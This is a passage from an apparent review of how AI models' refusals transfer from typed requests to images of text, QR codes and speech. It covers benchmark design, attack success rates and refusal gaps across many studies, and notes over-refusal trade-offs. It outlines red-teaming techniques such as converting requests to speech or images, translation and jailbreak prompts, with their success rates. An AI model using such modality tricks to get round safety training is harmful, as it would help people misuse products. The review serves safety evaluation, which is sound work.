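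Pan and colleagues used five language models as judges and took the majority verdict. People decided the cases that split three to two. On a sample of 500 answers, the majority agreed with human labels 89.6% of the time about harm and 92.8% about refusals. These figures combine all input forms, so they don't show whether agreement differed between forms. In a smaller test, people can do the checking themselves. The worked example has only 14 answers that count as harmful help, and a person could read all of those, plus a sample of the rest from each form, in an afternoon.

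### How many tries each request gets

A model sampled at a temperature above zero may refuse a request on one try and help on the next. If it helps with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it helps at least once in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At 4% per try, ten tries give a 34% chance of at least one harmful answer.

This arithmetic has made published comparisons misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the older one had only one. They also sent harmful prompts, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. The model gave harmful help at least once for 83% of the prompts. That is close to the 88% an earlier study reported for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, though the two studies used different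 judges.

Testers can make the same mistake with QR codes, since they may well retry a code until the model reads it. If the typed request got only one try, the QR code had more chances to get a harmful answer. Every form of input should get the same number of tries, fixed in advance.

Trying each request several times makes the results more precise. The tester can collect five answers to each request in each form, average each set of five, and then compare the averages between forms. Treating five answers to each of 200 requests as 1,000 independent results would overstate the evidence, because answers to the same request tend to be alike. Testers who care about determined attackers can also report the chance that at least one try succeeds, as long as they label it as a different measure.

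### The bare model and the whole product

Filters can create a gap between forms of input even when the model itself treats them the same. Suppose a model helps with 10% of harmful requests in both text and speech, and a filter that works only on typed text blocks 60% of the text requests the model would have helped with. The product's attack success rate is then 4% for text and 10% for speech. Anyone misusing the product could exploit this 6-point gap, but it comes from the filter, so it isn't evidence about the model's refusal training.

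Whether to test with the filters on or off depends on the question. Someone studying whether refusals carry over from typed text to QR codes or speech should test the model with the filters off, which usually only the developer can do, or use a model with public weights. Someone assessing the risk to the public should test the product as people use it. Either way, the typed requests and the QR codes should go through the same interface, because a consumer app may have different filters from the API and its own QR decoder. It also helps to record blocks by a filter as a separate outcome when the system identifies them.

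### Published measures of consistency

Omni-SafetyBench is the closest published match to the paired design. Pan and colleagues made 24 versions of each of 972 harmful requests, including typed text, writing shown in an image, speech, video and combinations of these, but no QR codes. They used speech-recognition and text-recognition software to check that the recordings and the written images contained the right words.

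Their consistency score summarizes the results for all 24 forms of input in one number. For each form, they combine the rates of harmful answers and refusals into a safety score from 0 to 1, counting only the items the model understood. They take the standard deviation σ of the 24 safety scores and calculate *e*^(−5σ). A model that is equally safe in every form gets a consistency score of 1, and the score falls as the safety scores vary more between forms.

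A model can respond consistently across forms of input without being safe. Unified-IO2-xxlarge was the most consistent of the 11 models, at 0.83, but also the least safe, with an average safety score of 0.30, and it failed about equally in every form. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost as consistent, at 0.82, and had a safety score of 0.78. VITA-1.5 was the least consistent, at 0.42. It gave harmful answers to 5% of the requests it understood when they came in a single form, and to about 37% when they came in a combination of forms.

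The score has no direction, so it can't show whether text is the stronger or weaker form, but the separate rates can. Among the requests it understood, MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 15.6% of those that were typed, 49.8% of those with speech and 62.3% of those with writing in an image. The gaps relative to typed requests are about +34 and +47 points. They are not quite refusal gaps as defined above, because the model may have understood different requests in each form. The researchers also converted only the key harmful phrase and adapted the typed instruction around it, so the accompanying text differs too. Neither problem is likely to account for gaps this large.

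The combined scores also need some caution because at least one doesn't match the published rates. For inputs that combine sound and pictures, Gemini 3 Pro's published rates are 27.5% harmful answers and 63.5% refusals. The paper's formula gives a safety score of about 0.64 for these rates, but its table lists 0.75. Averaging over several forms of input can't produce a difference that large.

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of acceptable answers with an image minus the share for a text-only control. A negative number means the model did worse with the image, so the sign is the opposite of the refusal gap's. All 16 models tested did consistently worse with images. However, each harmful request pairs an innocent image with an innocent text that are harmful only in combination, so the drop doesn't show the effect of simply converting a request from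 text to an image. Models with better safety results also tended to refuse more harmless requests, which is a good reason to report over-refusal alongside any gap.

The MLCommons benchmark's main figure, the Resilience Gap, looks very similar to the refusal gap. It is the share of acceptable answers to ordinary prompts minus the share for the same prompts after an attack. Since the share of acceptable answers is 1 − *A*, this equals the attack success rate with the attack minus the rate without it. Both shares use the same judge, as they should. For the five systems tested with images, the share of acceptable answers fell from 83.3% to 58.0%, a gap of about 25 points.

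But those systems received an image both before and after the attack. The benchmark has separate tracks for text alone and for text with images, each with its own prompts and grades, so its gap measures resistance to attacks within one kind of input, not consistency between kinds. MLCommons lists the benchmark as a draft release.

Subtracting one benchmark's refusal rate from another's would not show how much refusals differ between forms of input. Pan and colleagues found that when harmful requests came in a single form, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 65% of those it understood. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026), which used 520 different requests and a different judge, found that the same model refused more than 90%. That difference of more than 25 points is larger than many of the differences testers hope to detect.

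## What tests with written requests shown as images have found

Results for QR codes are scarce, so the nearest evidence comes from tests that show a model a picture of ordinary writing. For the sample request, a tester would write "tell me how to cut down a tree" in black letters on a white background and send the picture. As with a QR code, the words reach the model as part of an image, so a filter that checks only typed text misses them. But models read letters far better than QR codes, so a model that doesn't help with a harmful request written in a picture is much less likely to have simply failed to read it.

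Tests with pictures of writing still can't fully replace tests with QR codes. People often send models screenshots and photographed pages, so developers have good reason to include pictures of writing in refusal training and less reason to include QR codes. A model might therefore reliably refuse requests in pictures of writing but comply with the same requests in QR codes once it can decode them. The tests below can't rule this out because none of them used a QR code.

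### How well models read and use writing in an image

In *TIL*, a post introducing their benchmark ReadBench, Clavié and Brand (2025) turned passages and answer options from standard text benchmarks into screenshots and left the questions as typed text. Most of the nine models they tested did slightly worse with screenshots when the material took up less than a page, and all did much worse when it was longer. A one-sentence request is therefore among the easier cases. Image sharpness hardly mattered; Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well on a page 595 pixels wide, which looks blurry to a person, as on one 2,481 pixels wide.

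The models rarely had trouble with the same questions. Over a third of the questions caused a mismatch between text and screenshot for just one model, and none did so for all nine. Testers therefore can't assume that if one model reads an image correctly, another will too.

Shi (2026) found in *VLMs Read Aloud* that a model can copy out the words in a picture correctly and still fail to use them. Shi gave each model 300 questions and had it answer each one from the text of a passage containing the answer, from an image of that passage, and from its own transcript of the image. The read–use gap is the accuracy with the transcript minus the accuracy with the image. It covers only questions where the model recognised the answer in the picture, meaning that the answer appeared word for word in a second, separate transcript.

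With letters 15 pixels tall, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the answer to 84% of the questions. It answered 70.8% of those questions correctly from the original text, 66.4% from its own transcript and 55.7% from the image. The difference between the last two scores, 10.7 points, is the read–use gap. Most of the wrong answers were other names from the same passage, not misread words. Increasing the letter height to 24 pixels cut the gap to 3.8 points. The version with 32 billion parameters recognised more answers than the one with 2 billion (88% against 62%), but its gap was larger (14 points against about 11).

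Models that reason before answering had much smaller gaps or none. The two that Shi examined most closely quoted the passage in nearly nine in ten of their reasoning traces, which turned the picture's content into text. When Shi made these two models skip the reasoning, their gaps grew to 11 and 13 points. Among the newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol had a gap of 3.6 points and Gemini 4 Argon had none, but Shi tested them on only 90 questions, so 3.6 points is about three answers.

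Shi also blocked the answer's access to the picture layer by layer in Qwen3-VL-8B. About 81% of the picture's contribution to the answer came before the characters had become recognisable as words in the model's internal activations.

Counting correct transcripts therefore slightly overestimates how often a model could use a request. The overestimate is probably small for a single sentence in large type, because it has no other names that the model could confuse with the right one.

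### What each test compares

Derner and Batistič (2025) made the cleanest comparison of refusals in *Beyond Words*, sending the same harmful requests as typed text and as writing in a picture. The study by Ford and colleagues at Appen and its 2026 follow-up also compare typed prompts with image prompts, but the typed and image prompts differ in more than form. OpenAI's tests, most recently in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), include an image in every request and have no typed version for comparison.

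| Test | Year | Models | Same requests in both forms? | What the judge assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derner and Batistič | 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2-VL 72B | Yes | Refusal, and harmful or inappropriate content (judged by GPT-4o) | More harmful answers to pictures in 19 of 21 combinations of model and language |
| Ford and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B, Qwen VL Plus | No, only the same attack strategy | Harm on a five-point scale (judged by people) | 31% with images, 35% typed |
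| Follow-up by the same team | 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large, Qwen Omni | No, same prompts as in 2025 | Harm on the same scale (judged by people) | Nearly equal rates for three of four models |
| OpenAI | 2025 | ChatGPT agent, o3 | No typed version | Whether the output was unsafe | 93% to 100% not unsafe, depending on category |
| OpenAI | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | No typed version | Whether the response was safe | Astra generally better than Sol |

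### The same requests, typed and drawn

Derner and Batistič drew their requests from AttaQ, a public set of 1,402 harmful prompts in seven categories, such as deception and violence. They took three random samples of 140 prompts, used software to translate them into six languages besides English, and sent them to three models in June 2025. For the image version, they showed each request as a single line of black text on white and sent it with no typed text. They used GPT-4o to judge every answer.

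Each cell below gives the percentage for typed text, then for the picture. These results are from the conditions without a jailbreak prompt (added instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards).

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini, harmful | GPT-4.1 mini, refused | Llama 4 Scout, harmful | Llama 4 Scout, refused | Qwen2-VL, harmful | Qwen2-VL, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 → 5 | 87 → 81 | 11 → 4 | 74 → 84 | 2 → 3 | 87 → 86 |
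| Spanish | 1 → 10 | 84 → 73 | 2 → 4 | 85 → 79 | 1 → 2 | 90 → 88 |
| French | 1 → 13 | 80 → 68 | 4 → 8 | 82 → 76 | 1 → 4 | 87 → 82 |
| German | 2 → 19 | 79 → 61 | 5 → 5 | 79 → 82 | 4 → 7 | 84 → 80 |
| Czech | 1 → 15 | 81 → 67 | 4 → 19 | 80 → 61 | 2 → 22 | 86 → 62 |
| Slovenian | 2 → 21 | 79 → 54 | 5 → 22 | 73 → 53 | 9 → 29 | 75 → 52 |
| Valencian | 1 → 32 | 83 → 51 | 3 → 6 | 85 → 77 | 5 → 16 | 82 → 70 |

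The refusal gap depended heavily on the language. In English, it was +4 points for GPT-4.1 mini and +1 for Qwen2-VL, while Llama 4 Scout gave harmful answers less often to pictures than to typed text. The average English attack success rate across the three models was slightly lower for pictures (4.0%) than for typed text (4.7%). In Slovenian, the average rose from about 5% for typed text to 24% for pictures.

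GPT-4.1 mini shows most clearly how translating a request and presenting it as an image can combine to produce more harmful answers. The model answered harmfully to only 1% or 2% of typed requests in every language, and to 5% of English requests shown as images. When the images were in Valencian, the variety of Catalan spoken around Valencia, the rate rose to 32%. Testing this model only with typed translations and English images would have missed most of the problem.

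When requests were shown as pictures instead of typed, refusals fell by about as much as harmful answers rose. Averaged over the seven languages, GPT-4.1 mini refused requests shown as pictures 17 percentage points less often and gave harmful answers 15 points more often. The changes were 10 and 8 points for Qwen2-VL, and 7 and 5 for Llama 4 Scout. When the models stopped refusing, they therefore probably gave mostly harmful answers rather than confused or harmless ones, though averages can't confirm this for individual requests.

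One weakness is that a model may treat a picture of a question with no accompanying text as something to describe or translate, whereas a typed question plainly calls for an answer. A judge looking for "inappropriate" output might then flag the translation of a harmful sentence, even though the model gave no help. Including a neutral typed sentence in both versions would have removed this doubt. Derner and Batistič checked some of the judge's labels by hand and found them accurate overall, but give no agreement rate.

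The researchers also didn't check whether the models had read the pictures correctly. This matters less than it would for QR codes, because misreading would shrink a positive gap, not create one. Each percentage comes from 420 answers, so Qwen2-VL's 1-point rise in English is about four answers and could easily be due to chance. Chance couldn't easily explain rises of 15 or 20 points.

The researchers repeated the whole test with a jailbreak prompt. Averaged over languages, the attack success rate was then higher for pictures than for typed text, at 12% versus about 2% with GPT-4.1 mini, 16% versus 12% with Llama 4 Scout, and 13% versus 8% with Qwen2-VL. The prompt also told the model to respond directly to the text or image, so besides attacking the model's safeguards, it likely changed how the model treated a picture sent on its own. GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful answers to fewer pictures with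 the prompt (12%) than without it (16%).

Comparing plain typed text with a jailbroken picture would exaggerate the effect of the input form, because the difference also includes the effect of the jailbreak. For Llama 4 Scout in Czech, the figure rises from 4% with plain typed text to 19% with a plain picture and 28% with a jailbroken picture.

The attack success rate for plain pictures varied by type of harm. Averaged over models and languages, it was 17% for discrimination and 15% for harmful information, but 7% for personal data and 8% for substance abuse. Derner and Batistič published this breakdown only for pictures, so it can't show whether the refusal gap also varies by subject.

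All three models predate GPT-5, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the products people use now. Pan and colleagues found a larger gap than any of these when they tested MiniCPM-o 2.6 with writing in an image.

### Why the Appen results don't isolate the picture

The Appen study found slightly more harm from typed prompts than from prompts with images. This does not necessarily contradict Derner and Batistič, because the study's typed and image prompts did not contain the same requests. The two prompts in a pair share an attack strategy, such as role play, but their wording and even their subject can differ. In one pair, the image version shows a photograph of a singer and the typed version gives a singer's name. A model that declines to identify people from photographs would refuse the image version for that reason alone. In another pair, only the typed version names a particular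 landmark.

Only 89 of the 363 image prompts put the harmful text inside the image. In another 211, the harmful text was typed and the image was harmless, and the remaining 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text. The rates for each model combine all three kinds, so they mostly reflect how models handle typed requests accompanied by an image.

The attack success rates also count very mild harm. Seventeen people rated the 2,904 answers on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). The ratings published by Ford and colleagues show that their attack success rate is the share of ratings of 2 or higher, and a 2 means harm with negligible impact. If only ratings of 3 or higher count, the rates are lower but the pattern is the same. GPT-4o's rate is then 24% on typed prompts and 6% on image prompts, while Qwen VL Plus's is 26% and 36%.

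In February 2026 the same team published a follow-up, for which they sent the identical prompts to a newer model from each company:

| Company | Earlier model | With image | Typed | Newer model | With image | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
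| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

The earlier models' rates come from the original study. The follow-up's table differs from them by up to 2 points. Its text reports a rate of 4% for GPT-4o on typed prompts, but both tables list 30%.

The difference between image and typed prompts nearly disappeared for three of the four companies. For OpenAI, this was mainly because the newer model did worse with images. Its rate for image prompts more than tripled, while its rate for typed prompts fell slightly. Claude's rates rose for both kinds of prompt.

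Part of these rises may come from how people rated the answers. Twelve people rated the newer models' answers, compared with 17 in the first study, and a stricter group would produce higher rates. The newer GPT and Claude models also gave far fewer flat refusals, and an answer that engages with a request is more likely to be rated "mildly harmful" than one that declines. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the rises, because the red teamers could revise a prompt and try again when an earlier model refused, while the newer models received only the finished prompts, which should have made them look safer.

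### OpenAI's tests with images

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from early 2025, reports tests on disallowed requests that combined text and images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe output 99% of the time, and the reasoning model o1 did so 96% of the time. The models differed more in over-refusal, which means refusing requests they should answer. GPT-4.5 avoided it in 31% of cases, GPT-4o in 48% and o1 in 96%.

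On XSTest, a set of harmless typed questions that sound dangerous, all three models scored between 85% and 92%. These questions differ from those in the image tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 probably achieved their near-perfect safety with images partly by refusing too much. Excessive refusal may also help explain GPT-4o's low rate on image prompts in the Appen study.

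Later in 2025, with the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI introduced a new set of image tests and reported the share of outputs that were not unsafe:

| Category | ChatGPT agent | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Extremism | 99.1% | 95.8% |
| Illicit activity | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Attack planning | 99.5% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Erotic content | 99.4% | 98.2% |

ChatGPT agent could improve on these scores by at most about 2 points, even in its weakest category, so the test would need a very large number of requests to distinguish reliably between later models.

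OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It now calls the measure the safe completion rate, the share of responses that don't violate its safety policies. OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the drop in its hate score was not statistically significant.

These results do not give a refusal gap, because the disallowed requests combine text with an image and a model may respond safely because it recognises the harm in the typed part. The typed tests in the same system card cannot be used for comparison either, because OpenAI built them from difficult conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding ideally.

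Outside testers get lower scores with other requests. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 had the highest safe rate of the models tested on benchmarks that combine images and text, at 92.14%. Grok 4.1 Fast and Doubao 1.8 scored far lower. Scores fell as low as 44% on memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge. These scores, too, measure safety with images, and many of the failures have nothing to do with reading a request in an image.

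For recent models, the *MMAligner* results are closer to a paired comparison. They show large drops in refusals for GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These drops are compatible with OpenAI's high safety scores, because a model can answer safely without refusing.

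## What tests with spoken requests have found

Voice models can usually understand a spoken request, so these tests mostly avoid the main problem with QR codes, that the model can't read them. The evidence is also better than for QR codes, because several studies sent the same harmful requests as typed text and as speech. The difference in refusal rates ranged from almost zero to nearly 50 percentage points.

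### Turning text into speech

Text-to-speech software first normalises the text by writing out numbers, abbreviations and symbols as words. "Cut the 2 m plank to 3/4 of its length" becomes "cut the two metre plank to three quarters of its length". Next, the software works out how to pronounce each word, which can depend on the sentence, as with "bow" in "tie a bow" and "bow to the audience". It then sets how long each sound lasts, where the pauses fall, and how the pitch rises and falls. Finally, a component called a vocoder produces the sound wave in a chosen voice. Some systems combine several of these steps in one neural network. Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text*, used a small engine called Kokoro-82M, which has one part for rhythm and expression and a vocoder for the sound.

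The software should read the request about the tree correctly because it contains only ordinary words, but it could read "Plant it by 1/2" as "by one half", "by January second" or "by the first of February". If the software garbles the key term in a harmful request, the model is less likely to give harmful help, and speech will look safer than it is. Testers can catch many such errors by running speech recognition on the recordings and comparing the transcript with the original text, as Pan and colleagues did. But this check can miss a garbled word if the recogniser infers it from context and the model under test would not.

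Some text is hard to convey in speech, such as Python code, which depends on brackets and indentation, or a table, which depends on its layout. When OpenAI converted its tests to speech for GPT-4o, it left out such material or rewrote it first, reasoning that people were unlikely to read it aloud to a voice assistant. Spoken tests therefore provide little evidence about requests that contain code or formulas.

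Converting a request to speech also adds features such as accent, pace and tone of voice. A model that processes audio directly receives these along with the words, and any of them could affect whether it refuses. In a product that transcribes speech first, they matter only if they cause transcription errors or the transcript records them.

According to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, ChatGPT's original voice feature transcribed speech before answering it, and Advanced Voice Mode later replaced that process with a single model. Test results for the original version may therefore be of little use for judging later ones, even though the product kept its name.

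### GPT-4o, typed and spoken

OpenAI published an early comparison in August 2024. It converted its existing written safety tests to speech with its own software, Voice Engine, and played them to GPT-4o. It then transcribed the model's spoken answers and scored them with the same rule-based classifier it used for typed answers.

| Share of responses | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 95% | 93% |
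| Not an over-refusal | 81% | 82% |

If every unsafe response counts as harmful help, the attack success rate was 5% for typed requests and 7% for spoken ones, a refusal gap of +2 points. The model wrongly refused 19% of harmless typed requests and 18% of harmless spoken ones, so it didn't stay safe in speech by refusing more harmless requests.

An appendix to the same system card gives different figures for what appears to be the same kind of test. There, 99% of typed responses and 100% of spoken responses were not unsafe, and 89% of typed responses and 91% of spoken responses were not over-refusals, so speech did slightly better on both measures. The largest difference in any category was 3 points, for non-violent illegal activity, also in favour of speech. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ. It also doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't check whether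 a difference of 1 or 2 points is more than chance. It is uncertain whether speech or text was safer, but both sets of results suggest that the gap was small.

OpenAI concluded that its refusal training for text carried over to audio. The scores fit that explanation but don't prove it, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on recordings of many voices and ran a filter on transcripts of the conversations, both of which might have improved the scores.

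OpenAI also lists three limitations of the method. A bad result may come from the text-to-speech software instead of the model. Synthetic recordings may not represent real users, who speak with different intonation and emotion, often with background noise or other people talking. A transcript of the model's answer leaves out sound effects, background noise and changes of voice.

A transcript can leave out words that the model spoke. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how a user of the voice model gpt-realtime-2 heard nonsense two or three times in about two weeks while the logged transcript showed a normal answer. This is one person's unverified account, but testers can easily guard against the problem by transcribing the recorded answer themselves instead of relying on the product's log.

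### Newer voice models

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, from July 2026, has much more recent results for speech. One of its tests uses recordings from users who agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI compared the new models with those behind Advanced Voice Mode and found that neither of the two declines was statistically significant. Higher scores are safer:

| Category | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Change | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini | Change (mini) |
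|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | +0.23 | 0.60 | 0.94 | +0.34 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | +0.07 | 0.81 | 0.92 | +0.11 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | +0.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | none | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | none | 0.95 | 0.95 | none |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | −0.06 | 0.78 | 0.78 | none |

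The improvement on illicit behaviour is large, but the choice of test cases probably exaggerates it. OpenAI built the test around conversations in which the older models weren't yet responding ideally. A new model that was no safer overall, but failed in different conversations, would also have scored higher on it.

The scores can't be used to calculate a refusal gap, because OpenAI didn't publish results for the same requests as typed text. They also don't measure the voice model alone, since GPT-Live could pass harder requests to another model during the test, as it does in the product. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the users' recordings and then generated the model's responses, so it's unclear whether the model received the recordings or the transcripts. If it received the transcripts, this part of the evaluation tested how the model handles the things people say aloud, but not how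 it handles audio.

In a second test, OpenAI wrote difficult requests based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. The GPT-Live models did at least as well as their predecessors in every category. OpenAI takes strong results on this test as a sign that safety training transfers to speech when the risk is clear. It warns, however, that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that some users are persistent. Red teamers also tested the models with the surrounding safeguards switched off, but the card gives no rates for these tests.

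Google has published less on this question. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) describes a model for live voice conversations and reports that it answered 95.9% of questions correctly on a test of reasoning about speech. The card lists the kinds of safety evaluation Google carried out but gives no refusal scores for typed or spoken requests.

GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images but not audio, so its results don't show how it responds to speech. They may still matter indirectly, because OpenAI used Astra as the background model in one of its benchmarks of GPT-Live-1 for developers. In a setup like that, Astra's refusals would apply to any spoken request that the voice model passed on.

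### The effect of an added instruction

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang and colleagues found much larger gaps than OpenAI did. They took 350 harmful questions in seven categories from an existing dataset and converted them to speech with Google's software. They sent each recording with a typed instruction asking for detailed steps. They also sent each question as text, both with nearly the same instruction and alone.

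The models answered every question five times, and Meta's Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, judged the answers. The researchers repeated the whole experiment three times and averaged the results. These are the shares of all answers that were harmful:

| Model | Typed question alone | Typed, with instruction | Spoken, with instruction | Refusal gap with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
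| Qwen-Audio | 7.5% | 19.5% | 56.7% | +37 points |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.6% | 10.9% | 28.1% | +17 points |
| SALMONN-7B | 24.0% | 50.5% | 52.1% | +2 points |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.9% | 62.6% | 68.8% | +6 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | +0.3 points |

Without the middle column, the effect of speech would look far larger than it was. SALMONN-7B gave harmful answers to 24% of the bare typed questions and 52% of the spoken ones. The instruction alone accounts for more than 26 of those 28 points. For the two Qwen models, speech made a substantial difference even when the instruction was the same.

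Yang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 69% for spoken questions across the four models other than Gemini. They counted an attack as successful if any of the model's five answers to a question was harmful. When each answer is counted separately, the average is 51% for speech, compared with 36% for typed questions with the instruction. For Qwen2-Audio, the spoken rate is 28% per answer and 57% over five tries. Five independent tries at 28% would have given about 81%, so the model must have repeatedly given harmful answers to some questions and reliably refused others.

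Another of the paper's headline figures is a 45-point loss of safety for the Qwen audio models, compared with the text-only model that both were developed from. This figure combines two effects. The text-only model gave at least one harmful answer to 22% of the typed questions with the instruction. The two audio models averaged 36% on the same typed questions and 67% on the spoken ones. So about 14 of the 45 points are the difference between the audio models and the text-only model on typed questions, and the remaining 31 come from switching to speech.

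The SALMONN models rarely refused harmful requests even in text. Their developers built them on Vicuna, a language model without safety training, and many of their harmless answers were irrelevant to the request. Yang and colleagues compared the opening words of the answers and found that SALMONN-7B's harmful and harmless answers mostly began the same way. Qwen2-Audio's harmless answers, by contrast, were mostly explicit refusals. The small gaps for SALMONN therefore don't mean that its refusals carried over to speech.

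### Twelve models on the same requests

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, tested more models and usually found much smaller gaps. They collected 246 harmful requests, averaging 12 words, from four public datasets and converted them to speech with Google's software, using a neutral voice with an American accent. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as harmful help. Most of the benchmark is disguised requests and altered recordings, but the table covers only the plain requests. Its last column gives each model's accuracy on a spoken quiz of 455 harmless multiple-choice questions, as a rough guide to how well the model understands speech.

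| Model | Harmful help, typed | Harmful help, spoken | Refusal gap (points) | Spoken quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% | +49.3 | 27.3% |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% | +28.9 | 29.9% |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8% | 13.0% | +3.2 | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8% | 3.3% | +2.5 | 88.6% |
| DiVA | 5.3% | 7.7% | +2.4 | 36.0% |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.6% | 14.6% | +2.0 | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1% | 5.7% | +1.6 | 87.0% |
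| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7% | 19.5% | +0.8 | 52.5% |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.2% | 38.6% | +0.4 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% | +0.4 | 44.2% |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8% | 20.7% | −9.1 | 3.3% |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% | −28.9 | 9.7% |
| Average | 17.0% | 21.5% | +4.5 | 40.3% |

Eight of the twelve models have gaps between 0.4 and 3.2 points, but very large gaps for LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 raise the average to +4.5. LLaMA-Omni's harmful answers rose from about 24 to 145 when the same requests were spoken. Peng and colleagues attribute both large gaps to insufficient safety training on audio.

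Spirit LM and SpeechGPT look safer with speech, but Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor handling of audio. The quiz results support that explanation. Both models scored under 10%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which means they often failed to choose an option.

The quiz can't replace a read rate because it also tests general knowledge and whether the model answers in the right format. SALMONN-13B scored only 2.6%, yet it gave harmful help with nearly 39% of the spoken requests, so it must have understood at least those. Short requests are also easier to follow than the quiz questions, which averaged 19 seconds.

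The gaps for the two commercial models are based on very few harmful answers. GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful help with two typed requests and eight spoken ones. The exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03 if both typed requests were among the eight spoken ones and about 0.11 if neither was, but the published totals don't show how many overlapped. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful help with 10 typed requests and 14 spoken ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

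Six of the models require an audio input, so Peng and colleagues sent them a second of silence with each typed request. This ensured that both the typed and spoken conditions included a sound file. However, Yang and colleagues found that adding silence to typed questions changed how often the Qwen models gave harmful answers, though it had little effect on the SALMONN models.

### Why the results differ

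Both studies tested Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN-13B, which helps narrow down why their results disagree. Yang and colleagues found a gap of 17 points for Qwen2-Audio, while Peng and colleagues found almost none. But the two studies agree closely on bare typed requests. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 6.6% of them in one study and 6.9% in the other, and the rates for SALMONN-13B were 38.9% and 38.2%. The studies used different requests and judges, so some of this agreement may be luck, but it suggests that neither study was much stricter than the other.

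The studies differ more in what they sent with the recordings. Yang and colleagues added an instruction asking for detailed steps, while the plain recordings in JALMBench held only the request. Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate on speech was 28% with the instruction and 7% without it. The most likely explanation is that the model refuses a bare spoken request about as reliably as a typed one, but that asking for a detailed answer weakens its refusals more in speech than in text. Yang and colleagues also used a temperature of 1.0, which makes answers vary, while Peng and colleagues took each model's most likely words. Sending the same recordings with and without the instruction, at the same temperature, would show which difference matters.

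The choice of requests can matter just as much. Kumar and colleagues, at the security company Enkrypt AI, tested GPT-4o-Audio with requests converted to speech and not altered further. The attack success rate was close to zero for general harmful requests but 25% for technical ones about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The model, speech software and judge were the same for both sets, so the subject or phrasing of the requests must account for most of the difference. Some requests used role play or fictional settings instead of asking directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the same technical requests was 19%. Most of the other published figures average over subjects, which could hide a weakness in one of them.

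The 25% can't establish Kumar and colleagues' claim that speech bypasses safeguards that work on text, because they report no results for the audio models on typed requests. Their typed results come from other models, which accept images and include a different version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o-Audio might have helped with as many of these requests if the researchers had typed them. The sample is also small. The paper lists 600 technical recordings across six audio conditions, or about 100 for plain speech, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%.

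Peng and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to how they encode sound. Most of the models they tested convert speech into continuous vectors, whose numbers can take any value. Others convert it into discrete tokens from a fixed list, which the language model can process much like words. GLM-4-Voice, which turns every 0.08 seconds of sound into a token, had almost the same attack success rate for typed and spoken requests. The researchers conclude that discrete tokens, combined with training on mixed text and speech, are the most promising way to make refusals carry over from text to speech.

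The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Qwen2-Audio and VITA-1.5 use continuous vectors, yet their gaps are also 2 points or less. The other two models with discrete tokens, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, handle speech too poorly to be informative. The paper also gives two rates for GLM-4-Voice on what should be the same recordings, 19.5% in the comparison with typed text and 26.4% in the comparison of voices. With the higher rate, its gap would be almost 8 points, larger than for any other model except LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0.

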